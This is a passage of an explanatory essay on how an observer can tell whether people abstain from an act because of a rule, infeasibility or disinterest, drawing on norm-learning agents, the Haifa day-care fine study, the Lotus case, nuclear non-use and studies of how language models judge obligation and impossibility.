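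In one experiment, a learner watched three experienced agents who followed five rules, and considered 68 candidate rules. After 300 steps it had learned 83% of the real rules on average, but only 32% of the rules it believed in were real. One false rule prohibited moving when the river was more than 55% dirty. The river never got that dirty because the agents kept cleaning it, and the learner mistook this lack of occasion for a prohibition. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

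The learner also made the opposite mistake. Farmers had a duty to pay the cleaner in apples, but they had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner was only about 40% confident that the duty existed.

Oldenburg and Tan note that adding sanctions to their model would provide both evidence of a rule and a motive to follow it. A cleaner who complained about missing apples would have shown the learner that the farmers owed the cleaner apples. But sanctions would not have corrected the false rule about the river until the river got dirty enough for someone to move and go unpunished.

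Agents that assume shared rules can also create them. When Oldenburg and Tan put three learners together without any experienced agents, the learners tried out possible rules, took each other's compliance as evidence, and eventually agreed on a set of rules, many of which served no purpose. An outside observer would have seen agents avoiding certain acts because of a rule that nobody had proposed or enforced.

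### Rules that nobody breaks

If each crossing has a 31% chance of drawing a rebuke, the newcomer's chance of seeing at least one rebuke among 1,000 walkers depends heavily on how many of them cross.

| Share of walkers who break the rule | Crossings to expect | Chance of at least one rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 27% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 3% |
| None | 0 | 0% |

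Fear of punishment may be the only thing keeping people off the grass, but if it deters everyone, nobody is ever punished. A newcomer then sees no punishment, just as they would at a lawn that people avoid because it is wet.

Savarimuthu and colleagues point out that sanctions may be absent because nobody is willing to punish or because everyone has accepted the rule. Their agents can't tell which, and drop a rule when they stop seeing evidence for it. If the rule is still in force, an agent that drops it may find out only by breaking it.

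The same problem arises for agents that learn when to punish. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents shared a record of every occasion on which one could have zapped another with a beam, and whether it did. Each agent trained a classifier on this record to predict what the group would punish, and received a small extra reward for punishing in line with the prediction. But once punishment has eliminated an act, the record gains no new examples of it, and the classifier may stop predicting that the group would punish it.

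To prevent this, Vinitsky and colleagues stopped the classifiers from learning after a fixed time. When they let the classifiers keep learning in one of their two games, the group's total reward rose early and then quickly fell. They couldn't establish why. The agents may have forgotten to punish an act that had disappeared, which allowed it to return, or they may have learned from stray zaps to punish cooperative agents.

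An observer can partly avoid the paradox by watching those least likely to know the rule, such as tourists, small children and students in their first week. Savarimuthu and colleagues suggest that the observer could also commit the suspected offence and see what happens. The newcomer could step onto the grass, but if nobody objected, the odds of a rule would fall by only 30%. Seven crossings without an objection would reduce even odds to about 1 to 12. Observers can't use this test for serious acts.

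### Unenforced rules and private grudges

The absence of rebukes can also mislead an observer when people do break the rule. In Israel in 1998, the fine for not picking up after a dog was 360 shekels, but Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) report in *A Fine is a Price* that nobody enforced it. If violations of a rule never draw rebukes, the lack of a rebuke is no evidence against the rule. But an observer who assumed that 31% of violations draw a rebuke, and who saw ten owners leave the mess without being rebuked, would put the odds at about 35 to 1 against a rule. An owner who does clean up may still do so because of the rule, out of respect for the law or for other people.

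Rebukes can also make a newcomer too confident that a rule exists. Suppose a gardener who has no authority over the lawn, and whose view nobody shares, shouts at anyone who steps on it. A newcomer who hears five shouts and treats them as independent will multiply the odds of a rule by 15.7 for each shout, or by about 950,000 in total. But the gardener would have shouted every time whether or not there was a rule, so the last four shouts add almost nothing to the first. Rebukes from five strangers would be much stronger evidence. Cranefield and colleagues suggest that a future version of their method could consider who is punishing whom, for instance by giving less weight to someone who often punishes trustworthy people.

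Some punishment doesn't express disapproval. In Vinitsky and colleagues' work, agents could zap a rival to get its berries, and the record of zaps counted these attacks as disapproval along with the rest. A person might shout at people on the lawn to keep a sunny spot. The newcomer could check whether the shouting stops when the shouter has nothing to gain, and whether bystanders take the shouter's side.

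### When a fine is a price

People may treat a penalty as a charge for a service even when it is official, reliable and unconnected with any grudge. The best-known evidence comes from Gneezy and Rustichini's study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., but some parents came late, so a teacher had to stay with their children. The contract didn't specify any consequence for lateness.

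The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. They withdrew the fine at the start of week 17, and the study continued until week 20. The other four centres never had a fine.

| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
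|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres with no fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) summarises the popular explanation that the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something parents could buy. That time was also cheap, since a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents rarely came more than half an hour late.

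Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on a change in the parents' sense of obligation. Before the fine, parents didn't know what the centre would do if they were late too often, and might have feared that it would expel their child. They could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. Withdrawing the fine didn't bring back the earlier fear, so parents had no reason to become more punctual.

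By the definitions used here, both explanations involve a prohibition that existed before the fine and that the fine weakened, since parents were either following a rule against lateness or fearing the consequences of breaking it. There were no fines in the first four weeks and many in the next twelve, so an observer who treated each fine as a rebuke would have become more confident that there was a rule against lateness just as the rule was weakening.

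The study was small, and its authors don't claim that every fine has this effect. They expect a very large fine would have stopped parents from coming late. In a passage quoted by Econlib, the economist Ariel Rubinstein used the study to illustrate his complaint that behavioural economists accept "sexy" results without enough criticism.

Gneezy and Rustichini ran the experiment again with changes that Rubinstein had suggested, including permission for him to phone the managers about it. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) again covered six centres with a fine of 10 shekels and four without. Late arrivals rose in the centres with the fine, and this time they rose significantly further after it ended. The study also tracked individual families and found that lateness increased most among those who had been late most often before the fine. One would expect this if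 the fine were a price, since these families presumably had the most use for extra time, but they might also have had the most to fear from an unknown penalty.

To find out whether a penalty is a fine or a fee, an observer could look at what happens after somebody pays it. If the teachers are as friendly as ever to a parent who comes late every day and always pays, the charge is probably a fee. If they still complain, or the manager threatens to expel the child, there is probably a rule against lateness that paying doesn't satisfy.

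## Evidence from what people say about why they abstain

The newcomer could also ask the next person on the bench why nobody crosses the lawn. The answer "it isn't allowed" would settle the question if the speaker knew the reason and was telling the truth. Courts have had to decide how much such statements prove, especially in international law, much of which is unwritten.

A custom binds states only if they generally follow it and also accept it as law. Lawyers call this acceptance *opinio juris*. Without it, a practice that every state follows is just a habit. So a court deciding whether states are forbidden to do something they never do has to find out whether they believe the law forbids it.

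### A collision off Lesbos

Just before midnight on 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* and a Turkish coal ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, collided on the high seas off Lesbos. The *Boz-Kourt* broke in two and sank, killing eight Turks. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the police arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, along with the Turkish captain. A Turkish court sentenced Demons to 80 days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds, and gave the captain a slightly heavier sentence.

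France protested that only a French court could try an officer for what he did aboard a French ship. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice (the forerunner of the International Court of Justice), which ruled in 1927.

Collisions between ships often led to disputes over jurisdiction in civil courts, but hardly ever in criminal ones. In one of its arguments, France inferred from this that states left prosecutions to the country whose flag the ship flew, and that by doing so they had tacitly agreed that they were required to.

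The court replied that, even if France was right about the facts, they showed only that states had often abstained from prosecuting. This would amount to a custom only if states had abstained because they were "conscious of having a duty to abstain". A state might instead have abstained because the foreign officer had sailed away before anyone could arrest him, or because the government thought a conviction wasn't worth a quarrel with France.

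The court also considered two cases in which a state did prosecute. Italian and Belgian courts had each heard a criminal case about a collision involving a foreign ship, one French and one German, and neither France nor Germany had protested. The court thought they would hardly have kept quiet if they had believed the trials were illegal. The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

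Judge Loder, one of the dissenters, objected that the majority had treated everything as permitted unless a rule forbade it. He thought states were generally barred from punishing foreigners for acts abroad, so Turkey needed an accepted exception. When the evidence is ambiguous, the choice between these starting points can decide the case. A newcomer who reasoned like the majority would feel free to cross the lawn until somebody proved there was a ban, but Loder's reasoning would require proof that crossing was allowed.

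Loder also denied that a lack of international disputes could show that the law had changed. The majority had found the failure to prosecute ambiguous but the failure to protest revealing. This distinction is defensible, because France and Germany had an obvious reason to object, whereas many states may never have had a foreign officer to prosecute. Still, two cases are not many, and a government may decline to protest a trial for the sake of good relations.

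States later adopted a rule much like the one France had wanted. Under the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, only the ship's flag state or the officer's own country may prosecute after a collision. This doesn't prove that the court was wrong in 1927, since states use treaties to create new rules as well as to record existing ones.

### When doing nothing counts

In its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts that works for the UN General Assembly, accepts a state's inaction as evidence of a practice only if the state was aware that it was refraining. The Commission adds that this awareness cannot simply be assumed.

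Several of its tests correspond to the three explanations for an action that nobody takes.

| What the Commission wants to know | What the answer helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Did the states have an opportunity to act? | Infeasibility |
| Were they conscious of refraining? | Infeasibility through inattention |
| Did they refrain only out of courtesy, convenience or political calculation? | Disinterest |
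| Did they say that the law forbade the act? | Both, if the statement is sincere |

The Commission expects the last two questions to matter most for prohibitions, because there may be little to observe except inaction. The clearest evidence is a public statement that international law forbids the act. A statement at the time that no such rule exists can negate the effect of the practice.

The Commission gives more weight to restraint that disadvantages a state or goes against its clear interests. Programs that infer constraints from missing high-reward paths rely on the same reasoning. Both inferences can fail because an outsider may misjudge what the actor wanted.

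Under international law, a state's silence about another state's conduct counts as acceptance only if the silent state knew of the conduct, had the time and ability to respond, and had some reason to. Similarly, if a passer-by is looking at a phone when somebody crosses the lawn, the newcomer can't tell from the passer-by's silence whether crossing is allowed.

Even breaking a rule can provide evidence that the rule exists. The United Nations commentary quotes a ruling that when a state defends an apparent breach by appealing to an exception, it confirms the rule. A student who runs across the grass shouting "Sorry, I'm late for an exam!" likewise gives the newcomer good reason to think that people aren't supposed to cross.

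### Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so using one is infeasible for them. For the few that have them, non-use could reflect a rule, a lack of interest or a lack of occasion.

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court replied in its 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. Like the majority in the *Lotus* case, the judges looked for a prohibition and did not require states to show that they had permission. They found treaties that banned biological and chemical weapons but no comparable treaty on nuclear weapons.

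The remaining question was whether custom prohibited the use of nuclear weapons. Some states argued that half a century of non-use expressed a conviction that use was illegal. Nuclear powers and their allies replied that they had always reserved the right to use the weapons, and that circumstances that might justify doing so had fortunately not arisen. The International Court of Justice (1996) found states so divided over what non-use meant that it couldn't identify an *opinio juris*, a shared belief that the law prohibited use. It described a tension between a "nascent" legal conviction and continued reliance on deterrence.

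The judges concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally break the laws of war, but they couldn't say whether it would be illegal in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. In *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel*, the court's vice-president thought that fifty years of state practice, which the other side also used as evidence, supported the legality of use in certain circumstances.

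All five official nuclear-weapon states ratified a protocol promising not to use nuclear weapons against members of the treaty that makes Latin America a nuclear-free zone. Britain and the United States declared in writing that they might reconsider that promise if a member attacked with the support of a nuclear power. According to the International Court of Justice, none of the treaty's members objected to these declarations.

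Such statements are strong evidence against a complete legal ban by the Commission's standards, but they are weaker evidence of what the governments would do. As the court noted, deterrence works only if the intention to use the weapons is credible. A government that had privately decided never to use them would therefore have reason to make the same public statements as one willing to use them.

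Statements from countries that support a ban on nuclear weapons have a different weakness. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026) links the court's opinion to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 2021. The treaty's members have said clearly that they want the weapons banned, but none of them has any, so their restraint shows little about the effect of a rule.

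### Taboo, deterrence or military usefulness

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that leaders refrain from using nuclear weapons first partly because doing so has become morally unacceptable. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) distinguishes a taboo from ordinary caution. People who hold a taboo don't easily change their minds about whether an act is wrong when its costs and benefits change.

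A rival explanation is deterrence, in which leaders hold back because they fear retaliation. This explains restraint between nuclear powers well, but the United States also held back in Vietnam, whose communist government had no nuclear weapons. That government had nuclear-armed allies, so deterrence may explain part of that case too. Leaders may also hold back because nuclear weapons are rarely useful. An army that wants to capture a town has little reason to destroy and contaminate it if ordinary bombs would do. Both explanations count as disinterest under the definitions used here, because leaders weigh the act and prefer something else.

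Tannenwald relied heavily on records of what American officials said to one another. Such records are better evidence than speeches meant to deter an enemy, but officials have reasons to choose their words carefully in private too. An adviser who finds nuclear weapons abhorrent may argue that they wouldn't work, because generals are more likely to accept that argument.

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested whether the American public observes a taboo against using nuclear weapons. In its scenario, al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria, and the United States could destroy the laboratory with either conventional or nuclear weapons. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance, depending on the version each respondent read. Nearly a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear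 strike when the two were equally effective, and about half did when it was twice as likely to work.

Most respondents therefore had some aversion to nuclear weapons, since they avoided them when there was nothing to gain. But for many, a military advantage overcame it. Press and colleagues also found that opponents mainly worried about setting a precedent that might lead other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. A big enough benefit could outweigh this worry, since it is about consequences.

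Leaders may not feel the same way. Suppose they chose as the respondents did, a fifth of whom favored a nuclear strike even when it had no advantage. The chance that 15 such occasions would all pass without a nuclear attack is 0.8 to the power of 15, or about 4%. So either there have been few comparable occasions since 1945, or leaders are more reluctant than the public.

Later surveys also found substantial support for using nuclear weapons. Sagan and Valentino gave three representative groups of Americans mock news articles about a war with Iran that resembled the end of the war with Japan. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* reports that the results again suggested many Americans don't regard first use as a taboo. In experiments in the United States and India described by Lawfare, support ranged from 37% to 54%, and was no lower when an ally or partner carried out the attack. None of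 the targets in those experiments had nuclear weapons, so the results don't show what people would accept if they expected retaliation.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports less uniform results. Its researchers have run variations of the Iran scenario since 2019, and it concludes that people have no general approach to nuclear weapons, because their answers depend heavily on context and the individual.

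The main doubt about all these surveys is whether people would say the same if it mattered. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the scenarios are fictitious and remove the political stakes, so they ran an experiment before the 2016 American presidential election using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths* argues that theoretical weaknesses in this research limit what we can learn from it about past and future non-use. The reason for restraint matters when considering low-yield precision weapons, for example. Leaders who hold back because nuclear weapons kill too many civilians could be more willing to use one that kills fewer, but the lower death toll should make no difference to leaders who refuse to use anything nuclear.

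### Asking about three beliefs separately

If a survey's only question is "would you do it?", the answers combine several beliefs that researchers on social norms try to measure separately. Bicchieri asks people what they themselves think is right, what they expect others to do, and what they think others believe people should do.

Suppose the newcomer puts these questions to four walkers, none of whom ever crosses the lawn.

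| Walker | "Is it wrong to cross?" | "How many in 100 cross?" | "How many in 100 think it's wrong?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes wet grass | No | 0 | 5 |
| Follows a norm and agrees with it | Yes | 0 | 90 |
| Follows a norm but privately disagrees | No | 0 | 90 |
| Has a personal moral conviction | Yes | 0 | 5 |

All four give the same answer about what people do, which is all the newcomer could have learned by watching. They can be told apart by their other two answers.

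The answers don't prove that the expectations cause the behaviour. The third walker may expect disapproval and also hate wet shoes. Researchers can test this by describing situations in which other people behave or think differently and asking what the walker would do in each.

People may also give the answer that makes them look good. The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber reduced this problem in a 2013 study by paying people to guess other people's judgments. Participants read about a situation and rated how socially appropriate each possible action was. They earned money if their rating matched the most common one in their group. A student who thinks crossing the lawn is harmless, but expects most people to call it inappropriate, has a financial reason to answer "inappropriate".

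Krupka and Weber used these ratings to predict how people would share money with a stranger in different versions of an experiment. They also found that people would give up a fairly stable amount of money to act appropriately. In those experiments, at least, people seem to have weighed the norm against money rather than treating it as an absolute limit.

The payment rewards people for agreeing with one another, even if they are all mistaken. If walkers all wrongly expect one another to disapprove of crossing, they will all answer "inappropriate" and get paid. The method correctly finds their shared expectation, but the newcomer would also need to ask about personal views to discover that nobody supports the rule. The ratings also don't show whether an act is possible, since people could agree that it would be inappropriate to cross a lawn even if an impassable ditch blocked the way.

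### Honest mistakes

Even sincere testimony can be wrong about what other people think. Most of the Saudi husbands in the experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues underestimated how many of their neighbours supported women working outside the home. Asked why wives stayed at home, one of these men might have sincerely described a consensus that didn't exist. Anonymous questions about people's own opinions are safer than questions about what "everyone" thinks.

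People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Forty percent of shoppers chose the pair on the far right, and only 12% chose the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned position. A walker who has followed the path out of habit for years may likewise say they avoid the grass because it's wet, since that reason is plausible and the real one isn't memorable.

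It is particularly hard to ask people about options they never noticed. A walker who has never thought of crossing the lawn has no reason for not crossing it. Asking why they don't cross it makes them aware of the option, and they may then give a reason as if they had considered it before. It would be better to ask first which routes they know, and then mention the lawn.

People may follow a rule that they can't put into words. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) distinguishes explicit norms, such as laws and proverbs, which have a standard wording, from implicit norms, which don't. Most people know how close to stand to a stranger in a queue, but few could state the distance. According to the paper, people can sometimes explain an implicit norm, but not in wording that the whole community uses. Two people may therefore sincerely describe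 the same norm differently.

### Excuses and fear

Some people know why they abstain but prefer to give another reason. A colleague who finds dinner parties dull will probably say "I can't come, I have to work", which presents disinterest as infeasibility. Conversely, someone who can't afford a holiday may say that they don't like travelling, because it's less embarrassing. People tend to give whichever explanation causes them the least trouble, so an observer should consider how much trouble each possible answer would cause.

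Fear can lead almost everyone to give a false answer. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. If a government bans a party and then asks citizens why they don't join it, many will say that they have no interest in politics. They say this because of the ban, which is also why they don't join, so claims of disinterest are least reliable where a prohibition is harshest.

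One remedy is to make each person's answer impossible to interpret on its own. The statistician Stanley Warner introduced one such method, randomised response, in 1965. In one later version, everyone tosses a coin that only they can see. Those who get heads say "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly.

Suppose the newcomer uses this method to ask 1,000 students whether they have ever crossed the lawn at night, and 560 say yes. About 500 of them said yes because of the coin. The other 60 are among the 500 or so who answered honestly, so about 12% of students have crossed. No one can tell from a student's "yes" whether that student has crossed. The coin makes the estimate less precise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 18%, and the method fails if students don't trust it and say "no" regardless.

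### Three meanings of "I can't"

"I can't" can express any of the three explanations. A walker who says "I can't cross the lawn" may mean that the ditch is too wide, that the university forbids it, or that they can't bear to ruin their shoes. Experiments by Phillips and Cushman showed that people in a hurry may even judge an immoral act impossible.

Logicians avoid the ambiguity by using separate symbols. *A Logic of Inability* (2026) introduces an operator for what a group of agents is unable to bring about, separate from any for what they are forbidden to bring about. In ordinary English, "can't" can express either. In *The Deontic Gap*, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) counted words such as "can't", "cannot" and "couldn't" in large collections of text as expressions of obligation, but acknowledged that the same form can be used differently in different contexts.

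It often helps if the newcomer follows up by asking "What would happen if you tried?" One walker may say "I'd fall in", another "I'd get a fine" and a third "I'd have wet feet all day". A fourth may say "Nothing, but it would be wrong", the answer that a record of behaviour and penalties would be least likely to reveal.

### What language models learn from statements

Inverse reinforcement learning uses records of what people do. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mainly from text, which contains statements about rules, tastes and limits as well as accounts of behaviour. They therefore have evidence the newcomer on the bench lacks. A model can learn that murder is forbidden because people have written many times that it is.

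But how often people write about an act is a poor guide to how often they do it. Forbidden acts are common in newspapers and novels, and impossible ones are common in fantasy. People seldom write about acts that are merely unappealing, such as eating soup with a fork. A model that judged how normal an act is by its frequency in text would rate murder as more normal than many harmless things that nobody bothers to do. Models have to learn instead from what people say about the acts, including words that express obligation.

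Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, found that models relied too heavily on expressions such as "must" or "should" when judging obligation. They added such expressions to sentences from two datasets, one about duties and one about everyday common sense. People and OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated, from 0 to 5, how clearly each sentence expressed an obligation.

| Sentences | People, without the added words | People, with them | GPT-4o, without | GPT-4o, with |
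|---|---|---|---|---|
| About duties | 3.11 | 4.17 | 0.30 | 4.95 |
| About common sense | 1.90 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 4.90 |

The added words raised people's ratings by 1 to 1.5 points, but moved GPT-4o's ratings from almost no obligation to almost complete obligation. A model can therefore mistake advice such as "you should have an umbrella when it rains" for a duty. Without the added words, GPT-4o made the opposite mistake, missing duties that people recognised from the situation. "Must not" had a similar effect to "must".

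The wording of the question may explain part of this effect. In some of the tests, Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence was "deontic", a technical term for language about duty and permission, and a linguist might well say yes to any sentence containing "must". But the effect persisted when they asked whether the sentence required compliance in all cases. Giving the models worked examples with reasoning reduced the effect.

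Models also write about obligation differently than people do. In several collections of text, Hart and colleagues found that "should", "have to" and "can't" were less common in AI-generated writing than in human writing, while formal expressions such as "must" and "cannot" were at least as common. If later models are trained on such text, their training data may contain fewer of the everyday phrases people use to tell one another what is expected.

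### Impossible, unlikely or forbidden

A model that learns from statements should be able to tell an act that can't happen from one that could but doesn't. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) tested this with 70 sets of short phrases. They asked 149 people to sort the phrases into categories and another 50 to rate how likely each event was, from 0 to 100.

| Category | Example: baking a cake inside... | People who chose this category | Average likelihood rating |
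|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | an oven | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | an airfryer | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | a freezer | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | a sigh | 83% | 4.2 |

People rated impossible and inconceivable events as almost equally likely but still told them apart, so they must have used something besides likelihood. Hu and colleagues then used five language models to measure each phrase's surprisal, or how unexpected its words are. In all five, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable phrases. In a separate model that they tracked through training, the difference between improbable and impossible emerged late, much as it does in children.

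Averages can hide systematic mistakes. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) compared sentences describing impossible events with related words to sentences describing possible events with unrelated words. Language models tended to assign a higher probability to "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" than to "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", presumably because brakes are more closely related to cars. Under some conditions, every model they tested did worse than chance.

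A model may represent the distinction internally even when its word probabilities don't reflect it. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of sentences from different categories, such as impossible and probable, and averaged the differences in the models' internal activity. This gave them a direction from one category to the other, and they classified new pairs by checking which sentence lay further along it. In models with at least 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), this method matched or outperformed sentence probabilities, including on pairs designed to mislead.

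These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their errors are weak evidence of what the best current systems can do. The three studies also leave out forbidden acts. Stealing a cake is possible and not especially rare, so it doesn't fit naturally on a scale from probable to impossible.

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), GPT-4.5 predicted how appropriate people would find behaviour in 555 everyday scenarios, and its ratings explained 89% of the variation in the average human rating. The task was close to the one Krupka and Weber set their participants, and the model did it better than most individuals. But predicting ratings doesn't require a consistent grasp of what the rules imply. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often struggled to give consistent answers to logically equivalent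 questions about what is obligatory or permitted.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates questions much as Bicchieri does. It describes a person who has to decide whether to report someone, and asks models whether reporting is right, whether people do it, and what the model would do. A model that inferred rules only from what people do would tend to give the same answer to the first two questions.

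*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) also looks for the distinction inside models. In each of 14 models, researchers found components that changed the model's moral answer when they copied the component's output from one version of a sentence to another. Such a component might respond to any judgment of conduct, not just moral ones, so the researchers wrote 282 further pairs of sentences to check. Some were about morality, some were about prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence, and some didn't judge anyone's conduct. The comparison with prudence matters most here, because "it would be unwise to cross the lawn" gives a reason for disinterest, while "it would be wrong" expresses a prohibition.

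A model can't work out from general knowledge of norms why people avoid a particular lawn if nobody has written about it. *Reading the Room* (2026) therefore argues that a model must learn a group's norms on the spot by noticing which behaviour the group punishes, even though punishments often don't name the rule. When AI agents settle on the same behaviour, researchers have sometimes taken this as evidence of a norm, but *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that they also need to measure what the agents expect of one another. Unlike people, agents can be asked the same question thousands of times in slightly different words, which at least shows whether their answers are stable.
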